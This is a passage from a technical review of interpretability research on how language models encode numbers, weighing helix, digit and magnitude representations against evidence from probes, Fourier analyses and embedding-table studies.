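A probe can ignore most of a vector, but the whole vector affects PCA and representational similarity analysis. In a simplified helix, consecutive integers are 0.1 apart along a line, and the units digit is a position on a circle of radius 1. For the numbers 0 to 9, the line accounts for only 8 percent of the variance, and PCA finds the circle. For 0 to 99, the line accounts for 89 percent, and the first principal component is almost exactly the line. For 0 to 999, the line accounts for 99.9 percent. The encoding is the same in all three cases, and the units digit can be read from it perfectly in each.

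Distances follow a similar pattern. In this example, 47 is 1.0 away from 57, which has the same last digit, but 2.1 away from 52, so over short ranges the vectors seem to be organised by digits. Over long ranges, magnitude has more effect, and 47 is 5.0 away from 97 even though both end in 7. Researchers who sample widely spaced numbers will therefore mostly find the magnitude line.

The amount of variance a feature explains is also a poor guide to its importance. *Representation biases* (2025) trained small networks to classify inputs by two features, one easy and one hard. The task depended equally on both, but in the last hidden layer the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance and the hard one only about 5 percent. A units digit that explains 5 percent of the variance might likewise be as useful to a model as a magnitude line that explains 50 percent.

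*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* reports large effects at digit boundaries in most layers (above 0.8 standard deviations) but calls this structure subordinate to magnitude, because log-magnitude explains more of the distances. That ranking fairly describes the distances, but we can't infer from it which encoding is more precise or which one the model relies on.

### Is a wave with period 100 a tens digit?

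Kantamneni and Tegmark remark that decimal digits are a generalised helix with periods 10, 100 and so on. This is right for the units digit, which changes at every integer and repeats every ten. But the tens digit changes only at every tenth integer, while a smooth wave with period 100 moves a little at each one.

A probe can nevertheless read the tens digit from the smooth wave, and a short calculation shows how narrowly it succeeds. One integer takes up 3.6 degrees on the period-100 circle, a tenth of the 36-degree step between digits on the digit circle. The position of a number with tens digit d₁ and units digit d₀, measured in digit steps, is therefore

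position = d₁ + d₀/10

For the numbers 40 to 49 this runs from 4.0 to 4.9. Plain rounding would turn 45 to 49 into a 5. But a circular probe can rotate the circle, and the least-squares fit chooses the best rotation by itself, which is 16.2 degrees backwards, or 0.45 steps:

position − 0.45 = d₁ + (d₀ − 4.5)/10

The readings for 40 to 49 now run from 3.55 to 4.45. Every reading is within 0.45 steps of the correct tens digit, and rounding fails only beyond 0.5. The reading for 47, for example, is 4.25, which rounds to 4. Levy and Geva's probe would get a perfect score on this wave.

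However, the margin is very thin where the tens digit changes. The reading is 3.45 for 39 and 3.55 for 40, so a disturbance of 0.05 steps, or 1.8 degrees, is enough to change the digit. A true tens-digit circle would put 39 at 3 and 40 at 4, each 18 degrees from the boundary between them. Adding noise could therefore distinguish the two encodings. A smooth wave should produce most of its errors at boundaries such as 39 and 40, whereas a true digit code should fail equally often for every units digit.

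If the noise in the angle were normally distributed, a standard deviation of 5 degrees on the smooth wave would make the probe misread 11 percent of tens digits overall. The digit circle would reach the same error rate at a standard deviation of 11.2 degrees.

| Units digit of the number | Tens digit misread, smooth wave | Tens digit misread, digit circle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 9 | 36% | 11% |
| 1 or 8 | 14% | 11% |
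| 2 or 7 | 3.6% | 11% |
| 3 or 6 | 0.6% | 11% |
| 4 or 5 | 0.1% | 11% |

On the smooth wave, numbers ending in 0 or 9 account for two thirds of the errors. The direction of these errors is also predictable. If the units digit is read correctly, 39 becomes 49 and 40 becomes 30. A digit code also produces errors of exactly 10, so the size of the error can't distinguish the two hypotheses, but sorting a tens probe's mistakes by the number's last digit could.

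A Fourier spectrum would be a much less sensitive test. Over the numbers 0 to 99, a true tens-digit circle has 97 percent of its strength at period 100, and the smooth wave has all of its strength there. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to find two very faint peaks at periods of about 11.1 and 9.1, which hold most of the remaining 3 percent.

Many errors at the boundaries would be good evidence of a smooth wave, but a low error rate there wouldn't prove that the model has a tens digit. A linear probe can also compute the tens digit by subtracting the units digit from the number's size, as in 39 − 9 = 30 and 40 − 0 = 40. The helix makes this possible because a weighted sum of its waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, plus a constant, stays within 2 of the units digit. The resulting tens digit is therefore off by at most 0.2 before rounding, which leaves far more room for noise at the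 boundary than the smooth wave does.

### Errors near a boundary

The closest work to this test so far concerns carries. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3 4B, which writes one digit per token, add three ten-digit numbers at a time. They propose that the model estimates a continuous "carry potential" for each column. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry, 1. If the model's estimate is noisy, the carry should be wrong mainly when the potential is close to a whole number.

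The errors followed this pattern, with answers that missed a digit by one common when the potential was near a whole number and rare when it was halfway between two. The best fit had noise of about 0.05 and an R² of 0.80. At that noise level, a potential 0.05 away from a whole number leads to a wrong carry 16 percent of the time, and one 0.15 away almost never does.

Wen and colleagues could also read both a discrete and a continuous quantity from the same vector, the final hidden state before the model writes the fifth digit. One probe recovered the last digit of the column's sum with 98.6 percent accuracy. A second probe estimated the carry potential, and rounding its output down gave the correct carry 92.1 percent of the time. When the researchers pushed hidden states from one carry towards the next, the states near a boundary needed a smaller push to change the answer, which also suggests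 a continuous scale.

This is good evidence that one vector can combine a digit with a graded quantity, but the quantity is a carry in an unfinished sum, not the size of a number the model has read. Limited lookahead would also cause errors near whole numbers. This is because the model has to guess the carry when the next column adds up to 9, and the potential is then always between 0.9 and 1.2. *AI-rithmetic* found that a still simpler account often fits, in which the model flips a biased coin independently at every close carry. That account is compatible with noise in each column but doesn't require a continuous scale.

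Multiplication doesn't show the same pattern. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 products. For two-digit factors, the noise model fitted Qwen3.5 2B's errors worse than a flat line did. Qwen's answers were off by an average of 1.1 percent. Of 3,542 wrong tens digits, 92.7 percent still had the right parity, compared with about 44 percent expected by chance.

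A single digit circle predicts the opposite, because noise would turn a 4 into a 3 or a 5, both odd. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the model represents a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, possibly through a separate period-2 feature. They infer this from the model's answers and did not probe its hidden states. The effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models (68 and 70 percent) and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B, so it isn't a general property of language models.

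### Numbers as strings

Marjieh and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) provide a different kind of evidence for a mixture, collecting similarity ratings that blend string and numerical distance. They asked six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate the similarity of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 on a scale from 0 to 1, which takes a million questions per model.

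The string distance, called Levenshtein or edit distance, counts inserted, deleted and replaced characters, so it is 1 for 100 and 200. The numerical distance comes from psychology:

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

A tiny constant added to x and y makes the formula work for 0. The exponential undoes the logarithm, so the formula gives 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. The result is 0.13 for 685 and 785 but 0.008 for 785 and 791.

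The table shows how much of the variation in the ratings each distance explained, averaged over the models. In two of the conditions, Marjieh and colleagues used Python notation to mark the numbers as integers, as in int(785), or strings, as in str(785).

| Prompt | Both distances | Numerical only | Edit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain numbers | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Marked as integers | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
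| Marked as strings | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

Numerical distance explains more of the variation than edit distance does, but edit distance adds 12 percentage points for plain numbers and still adds about 8 for numbers marked as integers. For plain numbers, replacing the ratio-based distance with the plain difference |x − y| lowered the share the two distances explained together from 0.73 to 0.57. Edit distance mattered more in less familiar notation. For Llama 3.1 70B, it alone explained 11 percent of the variation in base 10 but 37 percent in base 4.

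The researchers describe this as a blend of number and string, but it could equally be a blend of a magnitude line and digits. For two three-digit numbers, the edit distance usually equals the number of places where their digits differ, which is also the distance expected from a code with a separate direction for each digit. The two measures give different values only for pairs such as 123 and 234, where all three digits differ but deleting the 1 and adding a 4 at the end takes just two edits.

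They then trained two linear probes on the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B at the end of the question, just before the model gives its rating. One probe predicts the numerical distance and the other predicts the edit distance. They used 9,500 pairs for training and evaluated the probes, at layer 25 of 32, on all 250,000 pairs of numbers below 500. The predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the true numerical distance and 0.65 with the true edit distance.

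Neither the edit-distance probe nor the numerical-distance probe isolated its target. The correlation between the two distances is only 0.27. If the edit-distance probe had picked up only edit distance, its correlation with numerical distance would have been about 0.17, but it was 0.53. The numerical probe's correlation with edit distance was 0.39 instead of about 0.24. Part of this overlap might come from the rating the model is about to write, which reflects both distances. The probes also detect a relation between two numbers, so they show that the model has both kinds of comparison available at that point. This is weaker than showing that the vector for 785 holds both encodings.

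The mixture can lead to wrong decisions. Marjieh and colleagues asked models to choose between two test tubes when they needed a compound at about 785 parts per million. One tube had 685 and the other 791. The second is much closer, but the first shares two digits with the target. Llama 3.1 8B chose the wrong tube in 37 percent of such cases, Llama 3.1 70B in 11 percent and GPT-4o in 0.02 percent. With five-digit concentrations, the error rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose to 47 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The mistake arises when a model counts matching digits without regard to their place value. A model could still choose correctly from the digits alone by comparing them from the left, because only 791 shares the target's first digit.

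## What can be read from the embedding table alone?

The tokeniser limits what the embedding table can hold about a number. Mistral 7B has one token per digit, so its table holds ten digit vectors and no vector for 375. The model looks up the same three vectors for 375, 573 and 735, so the table can't hold the order of the digits or the size of the number. Llama 3, Microsoft's Phi 4 and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 family of open models have a vector for every integer from 0 to 999. In those tables, the vector for 375 could hold its digits, its size or both.

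The token "375" has the same embedding vector when it stands alone as when it is part of a longer number. In 37512, for example, it contributes 37,500 instead of 375. Digits should be easier to learn from text than size because the token's digits stay the same across these uses while its size changes.

Wallace, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?*, trained small networks that could recover the size of numbers up to 1,000 well from the vectors of word2vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word one fixed vector. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Successor Heads*, studied attention heads that step from one item in an ordered list to the next, such as from Monday to Tuesday. They found features shared by numbers with the same last digit, but they examined vectors that the first MLP had already processed rather than the embedding table itself.

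### Exact integers from single vectors

Kadlčík and colleagues tested whether a probe can identify an exact integer from its vector in the embedding tables of Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. This is difficult because each table has only one vector per number. An ordinary classifier learns separate weights for every class, so it could output "375" only if it had been trained on the vector for 375.

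Their solution is to give the probe a description of every integer in advance:

score(n) = (P·e) · (Q·s(n))

Here e is the embedding vector and s(n) is a fixed list of values that describes the candidate n. The matrices P and Q turn both into lists of 100 values, and the probe picks the n whose list best matches the embedding's. In the sinusoidal probe, s(n) contains the heights of a fixed set of sine and cosine waves at n. The version described above, in which training also sets the frequencies, is more recent. In the binary probe, s(n) contains the binary digits of n. Two simpler probes round a weighted sum of the embedding's entries to the nearest integer, one of them after taking the exponential of the sum.

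They divided the 1,000 tokens into 20 parts and held out each part in turn. The probe learned to distinguish only the training numbers, but in the test it had to choose among all 1,000. The sinusoidal probe was nearly perfect in most models and consistently beat the other three probes. In the table of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, it misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Its accuracy was zero on random vectors and on a table with shuffled rows, so its correct answers depended on information in the embeddings.

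Exact recovery of a number from the embedding table doesn't by itself show whether the table encodes digits or magnitude, because a probe that returns 375 has recovered both the digits and the size. The success of a sinusoidal probe doesn't point specifically to digits either, since such a probe can also work on the names of months, which have no digits. Štefánik and colleagues fitted theirs to eleven months and tested it on the twelfth. At best, it placed 11 of the 12 months correctly in each of six models.

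The failure of the two simpler probes is weak evidence against a magnitude line. Kadlčík and colleagues present their result as contradicting Zhu and colleagues' finding that models encode numbers linearly, but they scored the simpler probes only on exact matches and did not report how well the probes' outputs correlated with the size of the numbers. Even if a direction in the embedding table accounted for 99.9 percent of the variance in the numbers from 0 to 999, rounding the value read from it would give the correct integer only about 4 percent of the time, assuming normally distributed errors.

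The fitting method may have widened the gap. As in Levy and Geva's test, the vectors have more entries than there are training numbers, so a least-squares fit can match the training data perfectly and still generalise poorly. But the sinusoidal probe first reduces each vector to 100 values. Comparing the sinusoidal and binary probes is fairer, because they differ only in how they represent the integers.

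### A table without waves

The sinusoidal probe did badly on OLMo 2 32B, and neither PCA nor a Fourier transform showed much of the wave pattern found in other models. But when Kadlčík and colleagues gave the model additions and subtractions with numbers below 1,000, it got only 0.05 percent of the additions and 0.37 percent of the subtractions wrong. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, whose table does have waves, got 0.21 and 0.17 percent wrong. So a model can do accurate arithmetic without a readable wave pattern in its table. OLMo 2 32B may use a different format, or its layers may build the usual one from what is in the table.

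In the other models, numbers that the probe misread turned up in a share of the arithmetic errors that ranged from none to 41 percent. These shares mean little without knowing how often the misread numbers occur in the problems. For the smallest Llama model this can be worked out. The only misread number that could appear in its additions was 4, which was in 0.4 percent of the problems but 4.6 percent of the errors. In the subtractions, 4, 977 and 999 were in 0.6 percent of the problems and 0.4 percent of the errors. So the additions support a link between odd vectors and wrong answers, and the subtractions don't. (Kadlčík and colleagues also tried repairing the four vectors.)

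### How similar are the tables of different models?

Štefánik and colleagues compared the embedding tables of eight Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. Vectors from two models can't be compared entry by entry, so the team used representational similarity analysis, which checks whether numbers that are close together in one table are also close together in the other. For every pair of models, agreement was higher for numbers than for 1,000 random word pieces that all the models share. Some pairs involving Phi models agreed less well.

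They then ranked the waves in each table by strength. A series of 1,000 numbers has about 500 possible frequencies, and the 63 strongest were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the largest cutoff with perfect agreement, so the perfect agreement partly reflects that choice. Still, eight independent rankings would be extremely unlikely to share their top 63 frequencies out of 500 by chance.

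They call these representations almost perfectly universal, a stronger claim than their sample supports. They left out models above 30 billion parameters for lack of hardware, which excluded OLMo 2 32B, the known exception. Random word pieces are also an easy baseline to beat. Numbers are a closely related set with an order and a shared spelling system, so comparing them with another such set would better show what is special to numbers.

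Finding the same frequencies in every table also does not establish what the waves are useful for. If the vectors change smoothly with the size of the number, the slowest waves will be strong in every table. If the vectors only distinguish round numbers from others, waves with period 10 will be strong in every table, even if nothing in the vectors separates a 3 from a 7.

### Peaks without readable digits

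Fu and colleagues show that this second possibility is real. They found Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every table they examined, including those of Llama 4, DeepSeek-V3 and several language models built without standard attention, as well as the older GloVe and FastText word vectors. They also found the same peaks without using a model, by applying the Fourier transform to counts of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in a training corpus.

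To find out when the units digit is actually readable, they trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, using the Llama 3 tokeniser. They fitted a linear classifier to the table and corrected its accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

T is the number of classes, which is 10 for the units digit. Guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 100 percent. The transformer's table scored 85 for the units digit, meaning the probe was right for 87 percent of held-out numbers. Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network (one that reads text through a running memory), scored 78. The LSTM from the previous section scored about 0 despite its strong peak, and the raw counts also scored about 0.

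### Scatter between and within classes

The explanation involves two kinds of spread among the 1,000 numbers, grouped by units digit into ten classes of 100. The between-class scatter S_B measures how far the average vectors of the ten classes lie from the overall average, and the within-class scatter S_W measures how far the numbers lie from the average of their own class.

A wave with period 10 has the same value at 7, 17, 27 and so on. It moves the average of that class and adds nothing to the spread inside it. The same goes for its overtones. Every other wave in the Fourier transform takes values that cancel out over the 100 members of a class, so it adds only to the spread inside. Fu and colleagues turn this into an exact identity:

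total of S_B = Φ/N

total of S_W = (strength of all other waves)/N

"Total" means the sum over all directions (the trace of the matrix), Φ is the combined strength of the period-10 wave and its overtones, and N is 1,000. Neither line includes the constant part of the vectors. A peak at period 10 therefore shows only that the class averages differ.

Their theorem has two halves. If Φ is zero, all ten averages coincide, and no linear probe can beat guessing. But Φ can be as large as one likes while the best linear probe stays arbitrarily close to guessing, which they prove with the one-entry vector described in the previous section. (The first half is slightly too strong as stated. If two even numbers sit at −10 and 10 on a line and two odd ones at −1 and 1, both averages are 0, yet a cut at 5 sorts three of the four correctly. It does hold for probes that work by separating averages.)

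What helps a probe is a direction v in which the averages are far apart compared with the spread inside the classes:

separability = largest value of (v·S_B·v) / (v·S_W·v)

A Fourier spectrum adds up each wave's strength over all the entries of the vectors, so it contains no information about directions. Fu and colleagues calculate that separability can vary by a factor of 9 times the condition number of S_W even when the wave strengths and the smallest within-class spread in any direction are fixed. The condition number is the ratio of the largest within-class variance in any direction to the smallest. It was 8,569 for the LSTM, which gives a factor of about 77,000. The LSTM's actual separability was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

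The raw counts are a simple case of the same problem. People write round numbers more often, so numbers ending in 0 have a higher average count than numbers ending in other digits. But people also write 10 far more often than 910, so counts differ more among numbers ending in 0 than the averages differ between final digits.

The LSTM fails because it lacks residual connections, the additions that carry a vector from layer to layer in a transformer. When Fu and colleagues added such connections to the LSTM, the condition number fell to 1,048 and the units-digit score rose from about 0 to 39. Making the LSTM shallower had no such effect.

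### What in the text makes the units digit readable?

A model could learn the units digit from the words around a number or from other numbers nearby. Fu and colleagues trained further transformers with some of this information removed. In some runs they cut the text into short windows, and in others they blocked attention so that only a few numbers could influence each other. In the swap condition they kept the words but replaced the numbers with a run of numbers from other documents, which preserves realistic number sequences but breaks their connection to the text.

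| Change to the training data | Units-digit score |
|---|---|
| None | 85 |
| At most 8 numbers can interact | 77 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72 |
| At most 2 numbers can interact | 53 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 52 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47 |
| No two numbers can interact | 45 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 41 |
| Numbers swapped with those of other documents | 29 |
| Every number redrawn at random | about 0 |

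The Fourier peaks were nearly the same in all of these runs, including the last one, which preserved only how often each number occurred overall.

No single source of information accounts for the full score. Words alone give 45 and sequences of numbers alone give 29. The most surprising result comes from windows of two tokens, where the model predicts each token only from the one before it. A probe on that model's vectors still gets the units digit right for 47 percent of numbers. A preference for round numbers after words such as "about" could distinguish 0 and 5 from the other digits, but some other pattern must distinguish the rest from one another.

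The training method also matters. The transformer scored 85 with Muon, a recent optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights), and 72 with the more common AdamW. For Mamba-2, another recurrent network, AdamW scored slightly higher. word2vec scored 29 on the same text. In the main transformer run, the peaks and the probe's accuracy grew together smoothly.

The transformer scored 85 for the units digit but only 64 for the remainder after division by 5, even though the units digit determines that remainder. A linear probe for the remainder has to put 2 and 7 in the same class, but these lie opposite each other on a digit circle. The probe therefore needs a separate wave with period 5, which seems to have been weaker in this small model.

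When Fu and colleagues trained two of these models further on addition, the one first trained on unaltered text learned faster than the one first trained on text with randomly redrawn numbers. This fits the idea that a readable units digit helps with arithmetic, but the second model had also missed everything else a model can learn about numbers from text.

### Tables trained on addition alone

The units digit can also become readable without training on text. Fu and colleagues also trained transformers from scratch on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, the remainders for 2, 5 and 10 became almost perfectly readable with either optimiser, and a circular probe correctly read the units digit of 84 percent of held-out numbers. When every number and every sum fitted into one token, the scores for these remainders stayed near zero and the circular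 probe was right for 11 percent. The frequencies of the peaks also changed with the optimiser and the random starting point.

Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model has to output. In a long sum, each output token is the sum of two three-digit groups plus any carry, minus 1,000 if the result is 1,000 or more, so the model has to learn arithmetic that wraps around at 1,000. Because these models use the same table for input and output, training pushes the number vectors to wrap around at 1,000 too, as waves whose periods divide 1,000 do. In the single-token problems, no sum exceeded 999, so the model didn't have to learn to wrap around.

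Length could also have caused the difference, so they repeated the comparison with six-digit addition in both formats. Only the model with three-digit tokens learned the usual waves and readable remainders. (The other model had up to a million number tokens to learn instead of a thousand, so it also saw each one far less often.)

Baeumel and colleagues, by contrast, could read every digit of a sum in small models that used whole-number tokens, but they probed hidden states late in the network, just before the answer. The layers can compute digits that the table doesn't separate, so the two results are compatible.

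The experiments with other bases are a problem for the wrap-around explanation, because remainders were readable after training in base 10 or 15 but not in base 16. In base 16, each output token wraps around at 16 or a power of 16, so the same pressure should favour waves with periods 2, 4, 8 and 16, but the peaks appeared at arbitrary frequencies. Fu and colleagues suggest that the base needs to be a product of two numbers with no common factor. Such a base would let addition split into two independent smaller problems. This condition matches all three results, but three bases are few, and it doesn't explain why a model trained in base 16 would fail to learn something as simple as parity.

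### More than the units digit

The embedding tables of large pretrained models contain more than this. Fu and colleagues ran the same linear probe on eight of them, using every number below 1,000 that has its own token. Each column gives the probe's score for the remainder after division by a different divisor.

| Model | Parameters | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
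| GPT-2 | 124M | 99 | −4 | 65 | 99 | −9 | −7 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.3B | 100 | 34 | 96 | 100 | −7 | −3 | 100 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 2.8B | 100 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 6 | 31 | 100 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2B | 100 | 74 | 99 | 100 | −10 | −1 | 100 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 7B | 100 | 49 | 84 | 100 | −8 | 3 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8B | 100 | 100 | 82 | 100 | −10 | 11 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 100 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 84 | 92 | 100 |

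(The eighth model, GPT-2 XL, resembles GPT-2.)

The units digit is almost perfectly readable in all of them, including the smallest, which has fewer parameters than the models Fu and colleagues trained themselves. The scores for 3 are more informative because divisibility by 3 depends on all the digits together. For example, 375 is divisible by 3 because 3 + 7 + 5 = 15, which is a multiple of 3. As with the base-5 digits in Levy and Geva's experiment, a linear probe couldn't sort the numbers perfectly from separate components for each digit. The tables of Llama 3 8B, Mamba 2.8B and DeepSeek-V3 must therefore hold something that combines the digits, such as a wave with period 3.

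Feucht and colleagues could not reliably recover a wave with period 3 from Llama 3.1 8B just before it answers an addition problem. Unless the two versions of the model differ in this respect, some of the information in the embedding table can no longer be recovered at that point.

Remainders tend to be more readable in larger models, though the remainder by 3 is more readable in Mamba 2.8B than in two larger models. In DeepSeek-V3, even the remainder by 7 is mostly readable. DeepSeek-V3 is both much larger and newer than the other models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size and training data.

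The scores may also explain why the binary probe did worse than the sinusoidal one. The last binary digit of a number is its parity, which is easy to read. The next two depend on the remainders after division by 4 and 8, for which Llama 3 8B scores 82 and 55.

None of these linear probes tests for the tens digit. The table must contain it, since the sinusoidal probe recovers whole numbers, but it could come from long-period waves, a component for the number's size, or a separate component for the tens digit.

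### Is there a magnitude line in the table?

There is little direct evidence for a magnitude line at the embedding output. Cacioli's two studies both recorded the embedding output along with the state after every layer, but *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* gives its correlations with logarithmic distance only for the upper half of each network. The paper also tested whether the gaps between successive numbers on the list grow with size. In Llama 3 8B, this test was positive at 31 of 33 positions, counting the embedding output as one position. The paper doesn't identify the two failures, so the embedding output could be one of them.

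Cacioli later summarises the logarithmic pattern as present at all layers, but for Mistral 7B this can't include the embedding output. The study measured each number at its last token, which in Mistral is its last digit. The 16 of the 26 numbers that end in 0, including 10, 200 and 1,000, therefore share the same vector at that stage. Among the main models, only Llama 3 could show a magnitude line at the embedding output.

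The extra distance between 9 and 10 doesn't help either. Cacioli reports that it was absent from the early layers of all six models, but gives no separate figure for the embedding output. In the four models that use one token per digit, the last tokens of 4 and 14 have the same vector at the embedding output, so the numbers from 4 to 20 can only become ordered in later layers.

A line in later layers also does not imply a line in the table. In a control experiment, Cacioli replaced the numbers with 17 invented words such as "glorp" and "blicket". Without further information, the words' hidden states showed no order. When a preamble listed the words in sequence, their hidden states lined up in that sequence, with a rank correlation of up to 0.97 in Phi-3.5-mini. The layers can therefore build this order from context, even though the input vectors have no such order.

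By contrast, Dutulescu and colleagues write that similarity between embeddings doesn't reliably follow numerical closeness. They give no measurement or citation for this claim, which motivates their method of adding a number's value to the input. Their models use one token per digit, so their tables have no vectors for 153 and 154, the pair in their example. In the Llama 3 tables, the sinusoidal probe tells such pairs apart almost without error.

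The narrower claim about similarity could still be right. If the embeddings encode the units digit strongly, similarity would be a poor guide to size even in a table with a clear magnitude line, as in the simplified helix, where 47 is closer to 57 than to 52.

The negative scores in the table of remainders hint at which numbers have similar vectors. Llama 3 8B's score of −10 for division by 7 means that the probe was right for 5.5 percent of numbers, where guessing gives 14.3 percent, and that gap is too large to be bad luck. A probe does worse than guessing when the vectors most similar to a held-out one usually belong to numbers with other remainders. Numbers that differ by 1, 10 or 100 never have the same remainder when divided by 7, so we would expect a negative score if similar vectors belong to numbers that are close in size or differ slightly in one digit. The score doesn't distinguish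 between these two explanations. Holding a number out also makes its remainder a little rarer in the training data, which can lower the score somewhat.

A better test would be to fit a regularised linear probe to the table and check how well it orders held-out numbers that share a hundreds digit, such as those from 400 to 499. Even a good result wouldn't show which encoding the table uses, because a linear probe can also compute a number's size from separate digit components.

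## What appears only after several layers?

A single-token number's embedding vector already identifies it, but for a number split into several tokens, such as "375" in Mistral 7B, the layers first have to move information about the earlier digits to the last token's position. The depth at which a number's digits and size become readable therefore depends on whether it is one token or several.

### How attention assembles a number

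Each layer has many attention heads. Each head computes its own weights for the current position and every earlier one, applies its own learned transformation to the vectors at those positions, and adds the weighted sum of the results to the current vector.

The last position needs the order of the digits as well as the digits themselves. A single head that gave equal weight to all three digits of 375 would add the same sum for 735, which also ends in 5, so the model couldn't tell the two numbers apart. Several heads can avoid this by attending at different distances. If one head copies the previous digit into one plane of the hidden state, and another copies the digit before that into a different plane, the last position holds the tens and hundreds digits separately. One layer is enough for this in principle, but the heads must also stop where the numeral begins, and finding that point may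 take another layer.

In Llama 3, a digit's place also depends on the length of the token that follows. The 7 in the token "137" is a tens digit in 1375 but a thousands digit in 137512.

### The first three layers

The accuracy of Levy and Geva's circular probes varies a good deal across layers and is especially low in the first three, so their averages start at layer 3.

The test covers the numbers from 1 to 2,000. At the embedding output, Mistral 7B has only ten different vectors at the last position, one per digit, so no probe could get more than 10 of the 2,000 numbers right, or 0.5 percent. In Llama 3 8B, each number up to 999 has its own vector, but all larger ones end in a one-digit token, which caps accuracy at 50 percent. From layer 3 on, probe accuracy averages more than 90 percent in both models, so the layers must have moved information about the earlier digits to the last position.

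Accuracy also stays fairly high after that. In Llama, the best layer reaches 96 percent and the average from layer 3 on is 91 percent, so at most about a third of those layers can be below 80 percent. Llama's low initial accuracy is weak evidence about single-token numbers, because half of the numbers in the test take two tokens.

A model could also assemble a number in a chain, working out 37 at the "7" and then using that result to form 375 at the "5". Each further digit would need another layer, so a four-digit number would need three. Levy and Geva's curves are consistent with this, but also with copying all the digits at once. Zhu and colleagues infer from interventions that models assemble the number from scratch at every position.

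The digits' layout keeps changing after they become readable. Sun and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, which splits numbers into single-digit tokens, the clusters for individual digits are arranged roughly in a circle and become clearer in deeper layers.

### From length to value

For longer numbers, Zhu and colleagues plotted their probe's estimates against the true values at three depths of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 blocks. After the first block, the estimates form horizontal lines because the probe assigns nearly the same value to numbers of the same length. After the eleventh block (their "layer 10"), the estimates are close to the true values. After the 31st, they are noisy again.

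Zhu and colleagues conjecture that the model first makes a rough estimate from a number's length and then refines it. The plots could also arise without such an estimate, if the digits become available a few layers after the length. Each layer has its own probe, and if a layer encodes only length, the best its probe can do is guess the same value for every number of that length.

The model may get the number's length from the position of its last digit in the prompt, without counting digits. The first number follows the same words in every prompt, so this position determines its length. Varying the number of words before the numeral would separate the two explanations. Either way, length alone is enough to explain the probe's high correlation after the first block.

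The noise in the late layers probably arises because training favours making room there for information about the next word. When Zhu and colleagues added the probe's readings of the two numbers to estimate their sum, the worst errors for the Llama 2 models were also large in late layers.

Yuchi and colleagues likewise found that probes can read a number's size accurately only after several layers. For numbers in scientific notation, though, the best probes were near the top of the network. Combining the exponent with the digits before it may take more layers than assembling an ordinary numeral.

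### How much of a long number reaches the last token?

Štefánik and colleagues tested how much of a long number a probe can recover exactly from the number's last token. They took BBC articles newer than the models and replaced the numbers in them with numbers of two to six tokens, up to 18 digits long. They trained sinusoidal probes to read the value of each earlier token from the hidden state at the last one.

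Llama 3.2 1B splits 375912648 into "375", "912" and "648". The probe identified the second-to-last token of such numbers with 99 percent accuracy from the state at the last token. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back.

In a six-token number, the fifth token back contains the first three digits, which matter most for the number's size. The last position therefore loses these digits while keeping less important ones exactly. It could still encode the number's rough size, because the probe counts as right only if it picks the correct value out of 1,000, and the number of tokens alone narrows down the order of magnitude. In Llama 2 7B, the first digit of a ten-digit number is nine tokens back, yet a probe can estimate the number's size well in the middle layers.

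The loss needn't harm the model's arithmetic either. Later positions can attend directly to the token "375", where the model still has its value.

### Why TunedLens missed the earlier tokens

But when Štefánik and colleagues used TunedLens, a general-purpose tool for decoding hidden states, they could recover number tokens no more than two positions later, and then only about half the time. They could still sometimes recover ordinary words five positions later. These results alone would suggest that the model loses numbers sooner than words.

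For each layer, TunedLens learns a linear map plus a constant that converts the hidden state into an approximation of the final one. It then applies the model's own output step to score every token in the vocabulary. It is trained to match the model's final prediction of the next token. After "375912", another "375" is rarely a good prediction, so training doesn't reward TunedLens for recovering it, even if the hidden state contains it.

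The format of the numbers makes this harder. Štefánik and colleagues found that middle layers encode numbers with a small set of waves, while the first and last layers use many more. TunedLens has to convert one format into the other with a single map that also handles all other text, and the conversion must be precise enough to distinguish 375 from 376.

They attribute the whole gap to TunedLens being a poor fit for numbers. But the comparison is uneven, because they trained the sinusoidal probe to recover earlier tokens, while TunedLens had no such training. This difference in training doesn't explain why TunedLens did better with words than with numbers. That may be because words from a few positions back often recur in ordinary text, and so keep a raised score as predictions, while groups of digits seldom recur.

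### Probes that work across layers

Single-token numbers show much more continuity across layers. Štefánik and colleagues' sinusoidal probes were highly accurate in most layers of six models, and the large majority of accuracies below 80 percent came from the first or last layer.

In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on a single middle layer also worked very well on other middle layers, even distant ones, but not on the first or last. In a second test, probes trained on all layers except one were then applied to the missing layer. Their accuracy was close to 100 percent for the middle layers of all six models. Both tests used numbers that weren't in the training data.

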